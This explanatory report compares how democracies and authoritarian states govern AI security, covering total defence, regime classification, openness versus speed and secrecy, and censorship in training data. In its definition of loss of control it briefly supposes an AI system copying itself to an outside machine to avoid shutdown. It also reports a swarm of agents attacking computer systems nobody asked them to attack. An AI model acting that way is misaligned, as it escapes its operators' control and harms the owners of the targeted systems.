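# Whole-of-society approaches to AI security in democracies and authoritarian states

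## What the question is and how regimes are compared

A whole-of-society approach to AI security is a policy that gives companies, researchers, civil society and citizens defined roles, alongside the state, in protecting a country from the dangers of AI. Civil society here means organised groups independent of both state and business, such as campaign groups, professional bodies and research institutes. On 22 June 2026, the heads of the cyber security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) called for a whole-of-society response to cyberattacks that use AI.

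Six officials signed the National Security Agency's (NSA) *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), including two Americans, the NSA's cybersecurity director and the acting director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). They expect the most capable AI models to transform both attack and defence within months rather than years. Their requests are mostly to boards and executives, who should give their security staff authority and money and make sure that controls hold up in a real incident. They want companies to expose fewer systems to the internet, patch faster, deal with software that no longer gets updates, tighten access, rehearse for breaches and use AI in their own defence. They also want secure design to become standard practice, and they address vendors explicitly. The statement gives no task to citizens, campaign groups, universities or the press.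 In substance, it calls for cooperation between government and business, which is one part of a whole-of-society approach. New Zealand's agency gives an example of such cooperation in NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action*, saying that it has access to frontier models and works with their providers and with vendors who have tested them.

All five governments are democracies. Their appeal raises the question of whether democracies govern AI risk better because they can enlist the rest of society, or whether authoritarian states do better through speed, secrecy and centralised capacity. An authoritarian state, or autocracy, is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free and fair elections.

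### Total defence and whole-of-society security

The idea is much older than AI. *From 'Total' to 'Comprehensive' National Defence* (Berzina, 2020) traces it to the Second World War, when a Swedish commission on civil defence law concluded that total war against a homeland called for a total defence, both civil and military. During the Cold War, the small or non-aligned states of Finland, Sweden, Switzerland, Austria and Yugoslavia took this furthest. They could not count on allies, so they tried to deter invasion by training and organising much of the population. Berzina cites a 1971 newspaper's figure of over a million Swedes working in defence organisations.

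Most of these countries let the system lapse or changed its purpose after 1990. Sweden helped the Baltic states set up total defence in the 1990s, but Latvia dropped the concept when it joined NATO. Russia's attacks on Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 revived the idea across the region. Pursiainen (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Contemporary Total Defence*, reviewed 65 publications on the subject and classed Finland as the country that had sustained its system throughout, Sweden and Norway as rebuilders, and the three Baltic states as latecomers.

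Pursiainen describes two pillars of total defence, whole-of-government and whole-of-society, which people often confuse. The European Commission's *European Preparedness Union Strategy* (2025) defines both. A whole-of-government approach coordinates public authorities, from local councils to EU bodies and from civilian agencies to the armed forces. A whole-of-society approach brings in citizens, local communities, civil society, businesses and scientists. For example, a cyber command that shares its data with the police and the health ministry is taking a whole-of-government approach. The approach would be whole-of-society if a bank, a university laboratory or a volunteer group had its own job in the plan. Pursiainen observes that latecomers to total defence tend to start with coordination inside government, because involving society requires a deeper change.

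Authoritarian states use the idea too, as Yugoslavia did under one-party rule. Singapore, which rates as an autocracy on the measure described below, launched its own Total Defence in 1984, modelled on Sweden's and Switzerland's, and added a digital pillar in 2019. Its defence minister called resilience "a whole-of-society effort" in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing* (Chan, 2026). China's Ministry of State Security wants to make mass participation in counter-espionage "normal", with channels for reporting suspicions and rewards for people who do so (Taipei Times, 2023). The Chinese Communist Party mobilises the entire society for state security through both persuasion and coercion, according to *China's state security strategy*, a comment from MERICS, a German research institute on China.

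Participation alone does not distinguish democracies from authoritarian states. A Chinese citizen with a number to call and the promise of a reward has a defined part in state security, but no safe way to investigate the ministry or publish a finding that embarrasses it. The democratic case depends on the freedom to contradict the state, and counting partnerships or volunteers does not measure it. Wide participation is also not always a safeguard. Berzina notes that Yugoslavia's system had spread weapons and training through the whole population, and that it helped bring on the violence once the country began to break apart.

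### What AI security covers

AI security means protection against four threats: misuse, AI-enabled attacks, model theft and loss of control. Misuse is harm that people do with an AI system they have access to, as when someone asks a chatbot for help in growing a dangerous pathogen. In an AI-enabled attack, an intruder might use a model to search a hospital's software for an unpatched flaw and write code to exploit it. The intruder is also misusing a model, but the two threats need different defences. A developer can refuse a request or cut off a user, while the hospital has to withstand the attack whichever model the intruder chose. Model theft includes a spy copying the file that contains a model. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot stop. For example, a system that runs a company's servers might copy itself to an outside machine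 before anyone can shut it down.

The Five Eyes statement concerns only AI-enabled attacks. Governments have decades of experience with cyberattacks but very little with loss of control over AI, so a regime that handles attacks well may still handle loss of control badly.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. Most leading American developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access, which lets them watch for abuse and close accounts. An open-weight model has weights that anyone may download. Outside researchers can study it freely, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data abroad. Theft of the weights is no longer an issue, but misuse is harder to police because the developer cannot recall the model or see what users do with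 it.

### How V-Dem classes regimes

Regime type is the way rulers gain power and answer for its use. The Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg produces one of the most widely used measures of it, asking more than 4,000 experts to score countries on hundreds of specific questions. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) uses these scores to sort countries into four classes. The table gives the end-of-2025 classes from *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) for the Five Eyes members and four other countries that matter for AI.

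| Class | Main criteria | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, plus the rule of law, civil liberties, and courts and a legislature that constrain the executive | Australia, Estonia, New Zealand |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections, with sufficient freedom of expression and association | Canada, United Kingdom, United States |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections for the executive and legislature, but without enough fairness or freedom | Singapore |
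| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the chief executive or for the legislature | China, United Arab Emirates |

To count as a democracy in the 2018 scheme, a country must score above 2, on a scale from 0 to 4, for having real multiparty elections, and above 2 for how free and fair those elections are. It must also score above 0.5 on the Electoral Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines 41 indicators of matters such as suffrage, free expression and free association. A democracy counts as liberal if it scores above 3 out of 4 on access to justice for men, access to justice for women, and transparent law enforcement, and above 0.8 on an index of civil liberties and checks on the executive. An autocracy is electoral if it scores above 1 for multiparty elections to both the executive and the legislature, and closed otherwise.

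The United States is hard to classify. Nord and colleagues did not class it as a liberal democracy for 2025, for the first time in over 50 years, though they mark it as close enough to the line that it might still be one. Its score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in one year, with an uncertainty range of 0.51 to 0.62, according to V-Dem's steering committee. The largest drops were in oversight of the executive, investigations by the legislature, freedom from media censorship, and academic and cultural freedom. Freedom of association and the conduct of elections changed little or not at all, although V-Dem scores elections only in years that have them. Advocates of the democratic approach rely on oversight and a free press. American evidence from 2023 therefore comes from a more open system than American evidence from 2026, and it would be a mistake to pool the two under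 "democracy".

There are reasons not to rely too heavily on the classes. V-Dem's steering committee endorses the main indices but not this typology. Our World in Data's *The “Regimes of the World” data* gives the example of Zambia, which one version of the data moved from autocracy to democracy in 2005 although its score had barely risen from 0.49. Lührmann and colleagues found that their scheme disagreed with other datasets in 7 to 12% of country-years. Electoral autocracy is especially hard to classify, and a comparison of datasets in The Loop's *A ‘cat-dog’ called electoral autocracy* put the chance that scholars agree on it at 34%. These problems don't cast doubt on the label for China or the Emirates, but they matter for Singapore, so a finding that holds only if Singapore counts as an autocracy is fragile.

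State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its decisions, is separate from regime type. V-Dem places the United Arab Emirates and South Sudan in the same class, but nobody would expect their cyber agencies to perform equally well. When an authoritarian government acts fast and thoroughly, the cause may be a well-paid and competent civil service, which a democracy such as Estonia or Denmark could also have. Measures of democracy partly capture state capacity, however. V-Dem's indicators include whether the state administration is impartial and follows rules, and the Economist Intelligence Unit, one of the three raters of American democracy that Pew Research Center (2026) compares, includes governance in its index. A capable bureaucracy can therefore raise a country's democracy score a little, so when a study finds that democracies manage hazards better, state capacity may partly explain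 the result.

### Six claims, and what would count as success

Three claims favour democracies. The first is that open institutions (a free press, independent courts, active legislatures and researchers who are free to publish) expose failures early and force someone to correct them. The second is that companies, which own the models and most of the networks under attack, may share more with a government whose demands they can challenge in court. The third is that independent civil society groups notice harms that neither officials nor companies have reason to look for, and keep up the pressure until rules change.

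The first claimed advantage of authoritarian states is speed, because a government with few veto players (people or bodies that must agree to a policy change) can issue or revise rules quickly. Secrecy is said to help because rivals and criminals learn less about a country's models, defences and unfixed flaws. Centralised capacity is said to let one authority direct companies, chips, data and skilled people to a single purpose, and stop a dangerous project by order.

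Few of these are exclusive to one side. The NSA is secretive, and MINDEF's *Cyber Defence Test and Experimentation Centre (CyTEC) and Sectoral Cyber Defence Teams* (2026) describes how Singapore's military cyber service works with industry. The claims are about degree, and some draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. In vulnerability disclosure, someone reports a software flaw, the maker fixes it and the details become public. This helps defenders everywhere, but it also shows attackers how to target systems that have not yet installed the fix. Whether openness or secrecy is safer in this case depends on how fast people patch.

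Testing the claims requires some idea of what good governance of AI risk would look like. For cyberattacks, the Five Eyes signatories name usable outcomes, which are earlier detection of flaws, faster response, and incidents that cost less and do less damage. Comparable outcomes are how often developers and police stop a harmful use before it succeeds, for misuse, and whether model weights stay with their owners, for theft. Loss of control is harder to assess because the outcome that matters most may not have happened anywhere yet. The best available signs are whether developers find dangerous behaviour before release, whether outsiders can check their findings, and whether operators can shut a system down. Raw incident counts are a poor guide because both censorship and good security lower them.

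Leading in AI capability is different from being secure. Benchmark scores, chips and sales show who builds the strongest systems, but a country could lead on all of them while its hospitals ran unpatched software. The two are somewhat connected, because strong models help defenders find flaws first, but New Zealand's agency gets that help through access to foreign companies' models.

### The two-country problem

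The main limit on all the evidence is that companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models. Comparing developers therefore means comparing one electoral democracy with one closed autocracy, and the two countries also differ in wealth, access to advanced chips, population and most of their history. If Chinese developers published fewer safety tests than American ones, the cause might be censorship, but it might also be tighter budgets, a shortage of chips or a younger industry. With two cases and at least as many rival explanations, no statistical technique can isolate the effect of the regime.

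The two cases are also not independent. In September 2026 the NSA (2026), together with the FBI and CISA, warned that Chinese companies were distilling American frontier models on an industrial scale. Distillation means training a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which transfers much of the existing model's ability without access to its weights. This comes close to theft. It also complicates the comparison, because whatever the capability gap between the two countries' models, some of a Chinese model's strengths and weaknesses may come from American models.

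The American downgrade does not cleanly isolate the effect of regime type on security. The regime score changed sharply while the companies and the country's size did not, but a new administration took office in the same year, the models also changed quickly, and one year is very little time for weaker oversight to visibly affect security.

Researchers can find more cases by studying older hazards, such as epidemics and disasters, or countries that buy, regulate and defend against AI without building frontier models. For some purposes, Estonia and Singapore make a fairer comparison than the United States and China. Both are small and took ideas about total defence from Sweden, but V-Dem classifies Estonia as a democracy and Singapore as an autocracy. Comparing them can help researchers understand defence against AI-enabled attacks, but it offers almost no evidence on whether a developer would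 lose control of its own system or admit that it had.

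## What theory predicts for open and authoritarian states

The three claims for democracies rest on four arguments: many people look for faults, voters punish leaders for failures they can see, outsiders can check promises, and people comply more willingly with rules they think are fair. The three claims for authoritarian states, about speed, secrecy and centralised capacity, rest on one argument each. All seven arguments are plausible, but all face serious objections. Simple arithmetic can show which assumptions they depend on, but not how large the effects are in real countries.

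### Many independent observers

Nobody can fix a fault in an AI system until someone notices it. The more people look for it independently, the more likely at least one of them is to find it. An open state lets more people look and publish what they find. If both premises hold, open states should find faults sooner.

Suppose that ten observers, such as a university laboratory, a newspaper and a rival company, each have a 20% chance of noticing a particular fault. If their chances are independent, all ten miss it with probability 0.8^10, or about 11%, so at least one finds it 89% of the time. If all ten instead rely on the developer's own safety report, which has a 20% chance of revealing the fault, the chance that any of them finds it is still only 20%.

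Observers in a democracy may be closer to the second case than they appear. Researchers outside an American AI company can test its released models, but they usually can't inspect the weights, the training process or the models the company keeps for itself. They may have something like the 89% chance of finding a flaw in a product that millions of people use, but something like the 20% chance of learning that the company had lost control of an internal model. Access matters more here than the number of observers, since even five independent observers would find the fault 67% of the time.

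An authoritarian state could also match the ten observers with a single inspectorate that can enter any company and finds 90% of faults, provided the inspectors report what they find. Adding observers produces more false alarms, which somebody has to sort from the real warnings. If each of the ten has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound system, there is a 40% chance that at least one will.

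### Leaders who can lose office

Finding a fault doesn't oblige anyone to act on it. Democratic leaders want to stay in office, voters punish failures they can see, and journalists and opposition parties have good reason to point them out. Theory therefore predicts that these leaders will work harder to prevent and correct failures. An authoritarian ruler can often suppress news of a failure, and doesn't risk losing a fair election if it gets out.

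Two leaks compared in Jack Goldsmith and Stuart Russell's *Strengths Become Vulnerabilities* (2018) illustrate this. (Goldsmith is a Harvard law professor. Russell was a British official on loan to Harvard, not the AI researcher.) The Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents, revealed corruption by Vladimir Putin and other powerful Russians, but Putin controlled how Russian media covered it. When Russia stole documents from the Democratic National Committee in 2016 and released them bit by bit, American media covered them continuously, and congressional committees and a special counsel investigated the operation. Goldsmith and Russell present this as an American weakness because an adversary could exploit the coverage, but the same publicity allows voters to hold leaders to account.

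Voters notice disasters more easily than prevented ones. A minister who funds years of model testing gets little credit if nothing happens, so elections may encourage good disaster response more than good prevention. This is a problem for loss of control of AI, because the first visible failure could also be the worst.

Authoritarian rulers are under pressure too, because they fear unrest. In *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang (2024) attributes China's early AI rules mainly to fear that the technology would undermine control over public discussion. Zhang also argues that the government had little incentive to regulate strictly, partly because job losses, discrimination and invasions of privacy had not yet threatened stability. Elected leaders respond to dangers that voters notice, and authoritarian rulers to dangers that threaten their rule, so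 both could neglect a highly technical danger that has not yet harmed anyone.

### Promises that outsiders can check

Some security measures only make sense if others take them too. A developer that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a state that slows its companies may fall behind a rival. Each will hold back only if it can tell whether the others are doing the same. Courts, journalists, whistleblowers and inspectors make broken promises easier to discover in an open state, so open states and their companies should find it easier to agree on such measures. A company that gives its own government access to its strongest model also takes less of a risk if a court can enforce the agreed limits on how officials use it.

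In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, proposes a plan to slow AI development that starts with outside verification. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators continuous access, much like an employee's, to verify safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic has committed to admitting the evaluators whatever its competitors do. Companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones to the extent that they could verify compliance, which Amodei expects to be difficult.

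Amodei cites a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators who work at Anthropic but are paid a fraction of what its employees earn would eventually apply for jobs there, and he compares the arrangement to Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen. If this is right, openness makes promises checkable only when the state enforces the checks, and a democracy that declines to regulate its developers gives up much of the advantage. A democracy's next government may also abandon its promises.

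### Willing compliance

AI security depends on many people whom no government can watch all the time. A hospital technician who notices something odd on the network, for example, has to decide whether to report it. People are more likely to report problems, and to follow security rules when nobody is looking, if they think the rules are fair and don't expect to be punished for bringing bad news. Democracies give people some say in the rules and some protection from arbitrary punishment, so democracies should get more cooperation for the same spending on enforcement.

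People in authoritarian states can also view AI favourably. In The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries' AI advantage*, Zhang cites a 2022 Ipsos survey that ranked China and Saudi Arabia as the countries most optimistic about AI. This suggests that an authoritarian government can introduce AI systems without widespread resistance, although optimism does not guarantee compliance and could even make people less careful.

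AI may also reduce rulers' need for willing people. Truex, in *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, quotes an earlier essay in which Amodei argues that the need for human enforcers limits repression, because people are sometimes unwilling to carry out inhumane orders. Governments with AI enforcers would escape that limit and could obtain more obedience. But security also depends on people reporting what the state doesn't know, such as a technician who notices something odd, and a machine that enforces known rules can't make the technician volunteer that information.

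### Few veto players

Nathan Gardels, editor-in-chief of the magazine Noema, makes the case for concentrated authority in *Why China Will Rule AI* (2026). AI is advancing faster than legislatures can respond, and every veto player can delay or dilute the response, so a state with fewer veto players should control AI better. Gardels observes that warnings from scientists, monarchs and the Pope have had no real effect. People suspect that company bosses who ask for regulation want a cartel, and the American president dismisses the worries as a "hoax". Gardels thinks open societies have no institution that could impose control and can at best hope that the companies slow down voluntarily. The Chinese Communist Party has the authority to impose control, and he expects it to thwart any machine that threatens its dominance.

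Rapley (2025) writes that the Chinese Communist Party cuts down business leaders when they show signs of becoming too powerful. Zhang found that China moved far faster in its 2020–2022 crackdown on technology companies than regulators do in America or Europe, where legislative procedure and judicial oversight often slow them down.

However, authority is of little use to a ruler who doesn't know about a problem. According to *Juking the Stats*, rulers use economic statistics to monitor lower officials because audits are expensive, and this gives the officials a reason to manipulate the figures. An official whose career depends on the growth of a local AI company would have a similar reason to hide a failed safety test. The ruler could let newspapers and independent researchers check the reports, but that is also risky. *Authoritarian Data Politics in Singapore* (2026) cites research showing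 that credible public economic data can help people organise mass protests against authoritarian governments.

The delay therefore comes before the decision rather than after it. Zhang sees this pattern in China's handling of Covid-19, the energy crisis of 2021 and the property market, where the government acted forcefully but so late that the damage was difficult or costly to reverse.

Rulers with few veto players can also act quickly on the wrong danger. Gardels himself says that aligning AI in China means aligning it with the Party's ideology. He quotes a list of AI threats that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published in September 2026. The list starts with political rumours and threats to ideological security, followed by cyberattacks and espionage. Official propaganda has described Western warnings about loss of control over AI as fear-mongering.

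Part of Gardels's complaint applies to the United States rather than to democracies in general. A British government with a parliamentary majority faces fewer veto players than an American president who needs both chambers of Congress. A democracy can also pass a law in advance that lets a regulator act without further votes.

### Secrecy

Goldsmith and Russell focus mainly on what they call soft cyber operations, which include espionage, ransomware, and the theft and publication of private documents. They argue that open countries are easier to attack because these countries reveal more about their losses, defences and legal limits.

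Publicity about intrusions weakens American deterrence. When the American government acknowledges a major intrusion against it, citizens expect a response. Officials name a culprit, but in public they rarely go beyond indictments and fairly weak sanctions. Other adversaries conclude that American defences are poor and that attacks go largely unpunished, so they become bolder. Secret retaliation doesn't deter them, because they can't see it. China and Russia presumably suffer serious losses too, but their governments are under less pressure to acknowledge them.

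Goldsmith and Russell add that the United States suffers far more public leaks than other countries. It has an enormous intelligence bureaucracy, seldom penalizes publishers for printing classified information, and treats leakers more mildly than an authoritarian state would. Law also limits its responses to cyberattacks. After North Korea hacked Sony, American officials considered a cyber operation that would have passed through another country's networks. James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, recalled that the lawyers objected and the government sanctioned some North Korean generals instead.

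The paper lists six American strengths that create weaknesses, but two of them, owning valuable commercial secrets and depending heavily on digital networks, come from wealth and connectivity, not democracy. North Korea makes a poor target mainly because it has little digital infrastructure. Goldsmith and Russell noted in 2018 that Chinese companies were acquiring more secrets worth stealing, so this part of the imbalance should shrink as China catches up. They did not claim that the disadvantages of digitalisation outweigh the benefits for the United States.

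Secrecy also hinders defenders, because if one bank hides the details of an intrusion, other banks can't guard against the same method. The argument about publicity applies to losses that a government cannot effectively redress, whereas disclosing a vulnerability gives defenders a fix, and is safer the faster they patch. In an interview for Conversations with Bill Kristol (2018), Goldsmith mentioned speculation that AI would help defenders find and patch flaws much more efficiently, though he said that defence had not yet caught up with attack.

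The value of secrecy also depends on the threat. Secrecy is clearly useful for protecting model weights, since outsiders can test a model without having them. Secrecy is much less useful when a developer discovers that its system has evaded control, because other developers could learn from the incident and attackers would often gain little from hearing about it.

Authoritarian states do not always choose secrecy. Gardels, in *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, calls it a paradox that a closed society is exporting open models while the most open society mostly sells closed ones. Outside researchers can study the open models, but they can't learn from the weights what went wrong during training, or which tests the developer ran but chose not to publish.

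### Power over data, money and companies

Zhang describes the Chinese state as a policymaker, investor, supplier and customer in the AI industry. These roles should help it build AI defences quickly and stop a dangerous project, either by ordering it to end or by withdrawing support.

In The Strategist, Zhang also applies the argument to the United Arab Emirates. Surveillance creates steady demand for facial recognition, which the EU has largely banned in public spaces. Emirati companies have trained models on anonymised hospital data, a state-funded institute developed the Falcon language model, and the national security adviser chairs G42, the country's leading AI company. Statistical studies can test whether state data makes AI companies more innovative. Even if it does, the argument is about capability, and it extends to security only if the state uses its power to improve security.

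A government has less reason to restrain an industry that it invests in, buys from and relies on for growth, and Zhang concludes that China's government lacks a strong commitment to strict AI regulation. She warns that this leniency could lead to accidents. Abrupt intervention can also do harm, as the crackdown on technology companies unnerved investors and deterred new businesses. Democratic governments also buy AI and want their companies to succeed, but courts and opposition parties can push for restraint.

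Censorship creates a different problem, because AI systems learn from text and censorship changes what people write. In *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias*, Yang and Roberts (2021) compared word embeddings that the same algorithm produced from two encyclopedias. Word embeddings are lists of numbers that represent words according to the other words they tend to appear with. One encyclopedia was Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The other was Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopedia that reviews edits before publishing them and had 16 times as many entries in 2019.

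Yang and Roberts measured how close words about democracy, freedom, protest and the Party were to favourable and unfavourable words in two sets of word embeddings, and found large differences between the sets. They then trained models to classify news headlines as positive or negative, changing only the embeddings. The models' predictions differed significantly for headlines on these subjects, so a developer can pass on the effects of censorship without intending to.

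This matters most to a government that uses AI to monitor its own society. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes the abstract of a later experiment by Eddie Yang, which used data on censorship in China. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI identified what to censor. Accuracy fell further in crises, when people reveal what they really think. In *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, Nathan Law (2026) explains that people who fear punishment censor themselves or use coded language, which leaves AI fewer examples to learn from. He adds that human censors still make the final decision in ambiguous cases. Law, a Hong Kong democracy activist, finds this encouraging, but his account of the mechanism agrees with Yang's.

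Rulers can get around part of the problem. Yang and Roberts (2023), in *The Authoritarian Data Problem*, point out that data from democracies is valuable for training repressive AI. Law thinks this data only partly fills the gap, because coded speech on Chinese platforms differs from political discussion elsewhere. Repression can also be subtle. Chatham House's *China's 'smart authoritarianism' has upended ideas about autocracies' limitations* (2025) describes how the Party delays access to information and drowns out dissent rather than relying on blanket bans, and notes that China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index that year. Many security tasks also have little to do with politics. A model that searches software for flaws learns mainly from code, which political censors have little reason to change. Censorship is therefore more likely to distort a government's understanding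 of its own people than to weaken its cyber defences.

The effects of censorship also cross borders. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that commercial models gave more positive answers about China's leaders and institutions when asked in Chinese than when asked the same questions in English. It also compared countries and found that models were more favourable to governments in the languages of countries with less media freedom, although this result is only a correlation. The tests date from 2023 and 2024, and Messing, a co-author, has since found that newer models memorise phrases from state media at substantially higher rates.

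Developers in open countries can at least discuss the problem of censored training data and try to correct it. For example, *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, describes applying extra filtering to Russian-language web pages because Russian law suppresses alternatives to the official view on some topics.

### The calibration dilemma

Even with perfect data, rulers would have to choose between two kinds of error. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this "the autocrat's calibration dilemma". A system that predicts who is dangerous gives each person a probability, and someone has to decide how high it must be before the police act. Lowering that threshold means missing fewer real threats but catching more innocent people, which provokes resentment.

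The dilemma is severe because real threats are rare. Suppose a population of 1,000,000 includes 100 real threats, and a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else. It flags 90 threats, misses 10, and also flags 9,999 innocent people. Fewer than one in a hundred of the people it flags are real threats.

Suppose the ruler then raises the threshold, so that the detector wrongly flags only 0.1% of innocent people but catches 60% of the threats. The list shrinks to about 1,060 people, of whom 60 are threats, but 40 threats now go undetected. Better technology would reduce both kinds of error, but the ruler would still have to trade one against the other.

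Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that politics makes the choice unstable. Citizens change their behaviour to avoid detection. Local officials whose careers depend on preventing unrest flag many people and manipulate the measures that Beijing uses to judge them. When people protest, the central government abruptly loosens control, as it did when it abandoned zero-Covid in late 2022. Anastasopoulos and Lian call this cycle "threshold whiplash". China's registry of algorithms lets the state see some systems' settings, but officials must still decide which kind of error to prefer.

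The same arithmetic applies to democracies. An American developer that used this detector to screen a million users for people trying to build biological weapons would also get 9,999 false alarms. The difference is that in an open state, someone who wrongly loses an account or lands on a watchlist can appeal, sue or talk to a journalist, and the operator learns from each successful complaint where the system goes wrong.

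This advantage has limits. People can't contest a decision they don't know about, and democracies keep secret watchlists too. Complaints also reveal only false alarms, because nobody appeals when a detector fails to flag them. An open state may therefore learn to flag fewer innocent people without getting better at finding the 10 threats it missed.

### Speed against correction

The case for speed and the case for openness come together in a simple question: is it better to act early and risk a mistake, or to act late and get it right more often? An illustrative model, with invented numbers, helps to answer it. Suppose that a new danger appears, and that a month without a rule does the same harm as a month under a wrong rule. Then:

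harm = months to act + (chance of a wrong rule × months to correct it)

A fast state acts in 4 months, has a 30% chance of getting the rule wrong, and needs 24 months to correct a mistake. Its expected harm is 4 + 0.3 × 24, or 11.2. A slow state acts in 24 months, has a 15% chance of getting the rule wrong, and needs 6 months to correct a mistake, so its expected harm is 24 + 0.15 × 6, or 24.9. The fast state does much better, even though it is twice as likely to make a mistake and takes four times as long to correct one. The table shows how much any one assumption would have to change for the two states to do equally well.

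| Assumption | Starting value | Value at which the states tie |
|---|---|---|
| Fast state's months to correct a wrong rule | 24 | About 70 |
| Fast state's chance of a wrong rule | 30% | About 87% |
| Slow state's months to act | 24 | About 10 |
| Harm of a month under a wrong rule, compared with a month without a rule | 1 | About 3.2 |

Seventy months is nearly six years. An authoritarian state could take that long to change a failing policy if nobody dared to report the failure, but China ended its zero-Covid policy after nearly three years, about half as long. On these numbers, advocates of democracy can't simply rely on its ability to correct mistakes.

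They have a better argument in the last row. A wrong rule can easily be three times as harmful as no rule, for example if officials certify a dangerous AI system as safe and hospitals install it on that basis. If the harm is irreversible, the chance that the rule is wrong matters far more than the time needed to correct it. The model therefore implies that speed is better for ordinary misuse, where a poor rule does limited damage, and that caution is better where one mistake could be catastrophic. Even then, caution helps only if the slower state finishes its rule before the harm occurs.

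A democracy could also act sooner. If the slow state cut its delay from 24 months to less than about 10 while keeping its lower error rate, it would do better than the fast state.

### Amodei on slow legislatures and a Chinese lead

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) agrees with Gardels that democratic lawmaking is too slow for AI. He writes that Congress may need several years to act, and that in that time AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a nation of geniuses in a data centre.

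Amodei thinks slowness is often for the best because governments have grave powers, so he doesn't conclude that democracies should have fewer veto players. Regulators may lack the information to make good decisions, and the effects of a technology are often hard to foresee until they are hard to manage. He argues that detailed rules in 2023 and 2024 would probably have missed the real risks, so Anthropic came to support laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures, test results and serious incidents. Now that the risks are clearer, he wants mandatory tests and audits modelled on aviation regulation, with power to block or reverse the release of a model that fails. In the model above, disclosure lowers the chance of a wrong rule, and a regulator with standing powers shortens the time to act.

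By September Amodei wanted companies to slow down as well, partly because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. But according to *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he thinks democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. In a passage Bauschard quotes, Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects the Chinese projects to run the alignment risks (the risks that AI systems will pursue aims their makers did not intend) that American companies are "carefully preventing". Even if China avoided those risks, he thinks it could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

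Amodei's company, Anthropic, has a stake in both arguments. It was preparing to go public when he wrote, and mandatory testing would require its competitors to adopt practices it says it already follows. Karpf accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of his proposals benefit Anthropic. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Palantir and Scale AI also invoked fear of China while pressing for a larger Pentagon budget for AI. These interests are a reason to examine each step of the argument closely, though the argument may still be right.

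Amodei's own evidence gives the claim about alignment little support. The worst incident he describes happened at an American company, and he says similar but less severe ones have occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic. He may be right that Chinese developers are less careful, but that can't be inferred from their form of government. It needs evidence about how they test their models.

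Bauschard disputes the military claim. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei never explains which capabilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long. Drones need factories, minerals, energy and trained soldiers as well as a good model. Bauschard also finds a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it will obey the Chinese state. And if China's leaders believed that the United States was about to gain an overwhelming advantage, they might attack before that happened.

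The size of the lead also matters. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* puts the gap between American and Chinese frontier models at roughly two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. If democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, they have two or three months to spare, far less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes to use to make AI safer. A longer slowdown would require an agreement with China and a way to verify its compliance.

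## Statistical studies of disasters, epidemics and cyberattacks

Floods, epidemics and cyberattacks occur almost everywhere, so researchers can compare dozens of democracies and authoritarian states instead of two, and can control for wealth, geography and the age of the population. But the results apply to AI only by analogy, and some of the analogies are poor.

*Democracy as a Security Asset* (Merkel, 2026) reviews three decades of this research. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which promotes democracy abroad, commissioned the review and the British Foreign Office paid for all of it, so both had an interest in its findings. Merkel ranks studies by how well their design can separate cause from coincidence. From strongest to weakest, the designs are randomised experiments, natural experiments, studies that follow the same countries over time, and simple comparisons between countries.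 Researchers cannot randomly assign regimes to countries, so most studies of disasters and epidemics fall into the last two groups. Merkel rates the evidence that democracies handle crises better as moderate, and the evidence on cyber conflict and cybersecurity as a little weaker.

### Disasters

If leaders who can lose office work harder to protect people, fewer people should die when a storm or earthquake hits a democracy. Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, tested this using annual disaster deaths in 73 countries from 1980 to 2002. Rich countries had as many disasters as poor ones but lost fewer people. Democracies and countries with better institutions also lost fewer people. Because democracies often have better institutions, it is hard to know which of the two saved lives.

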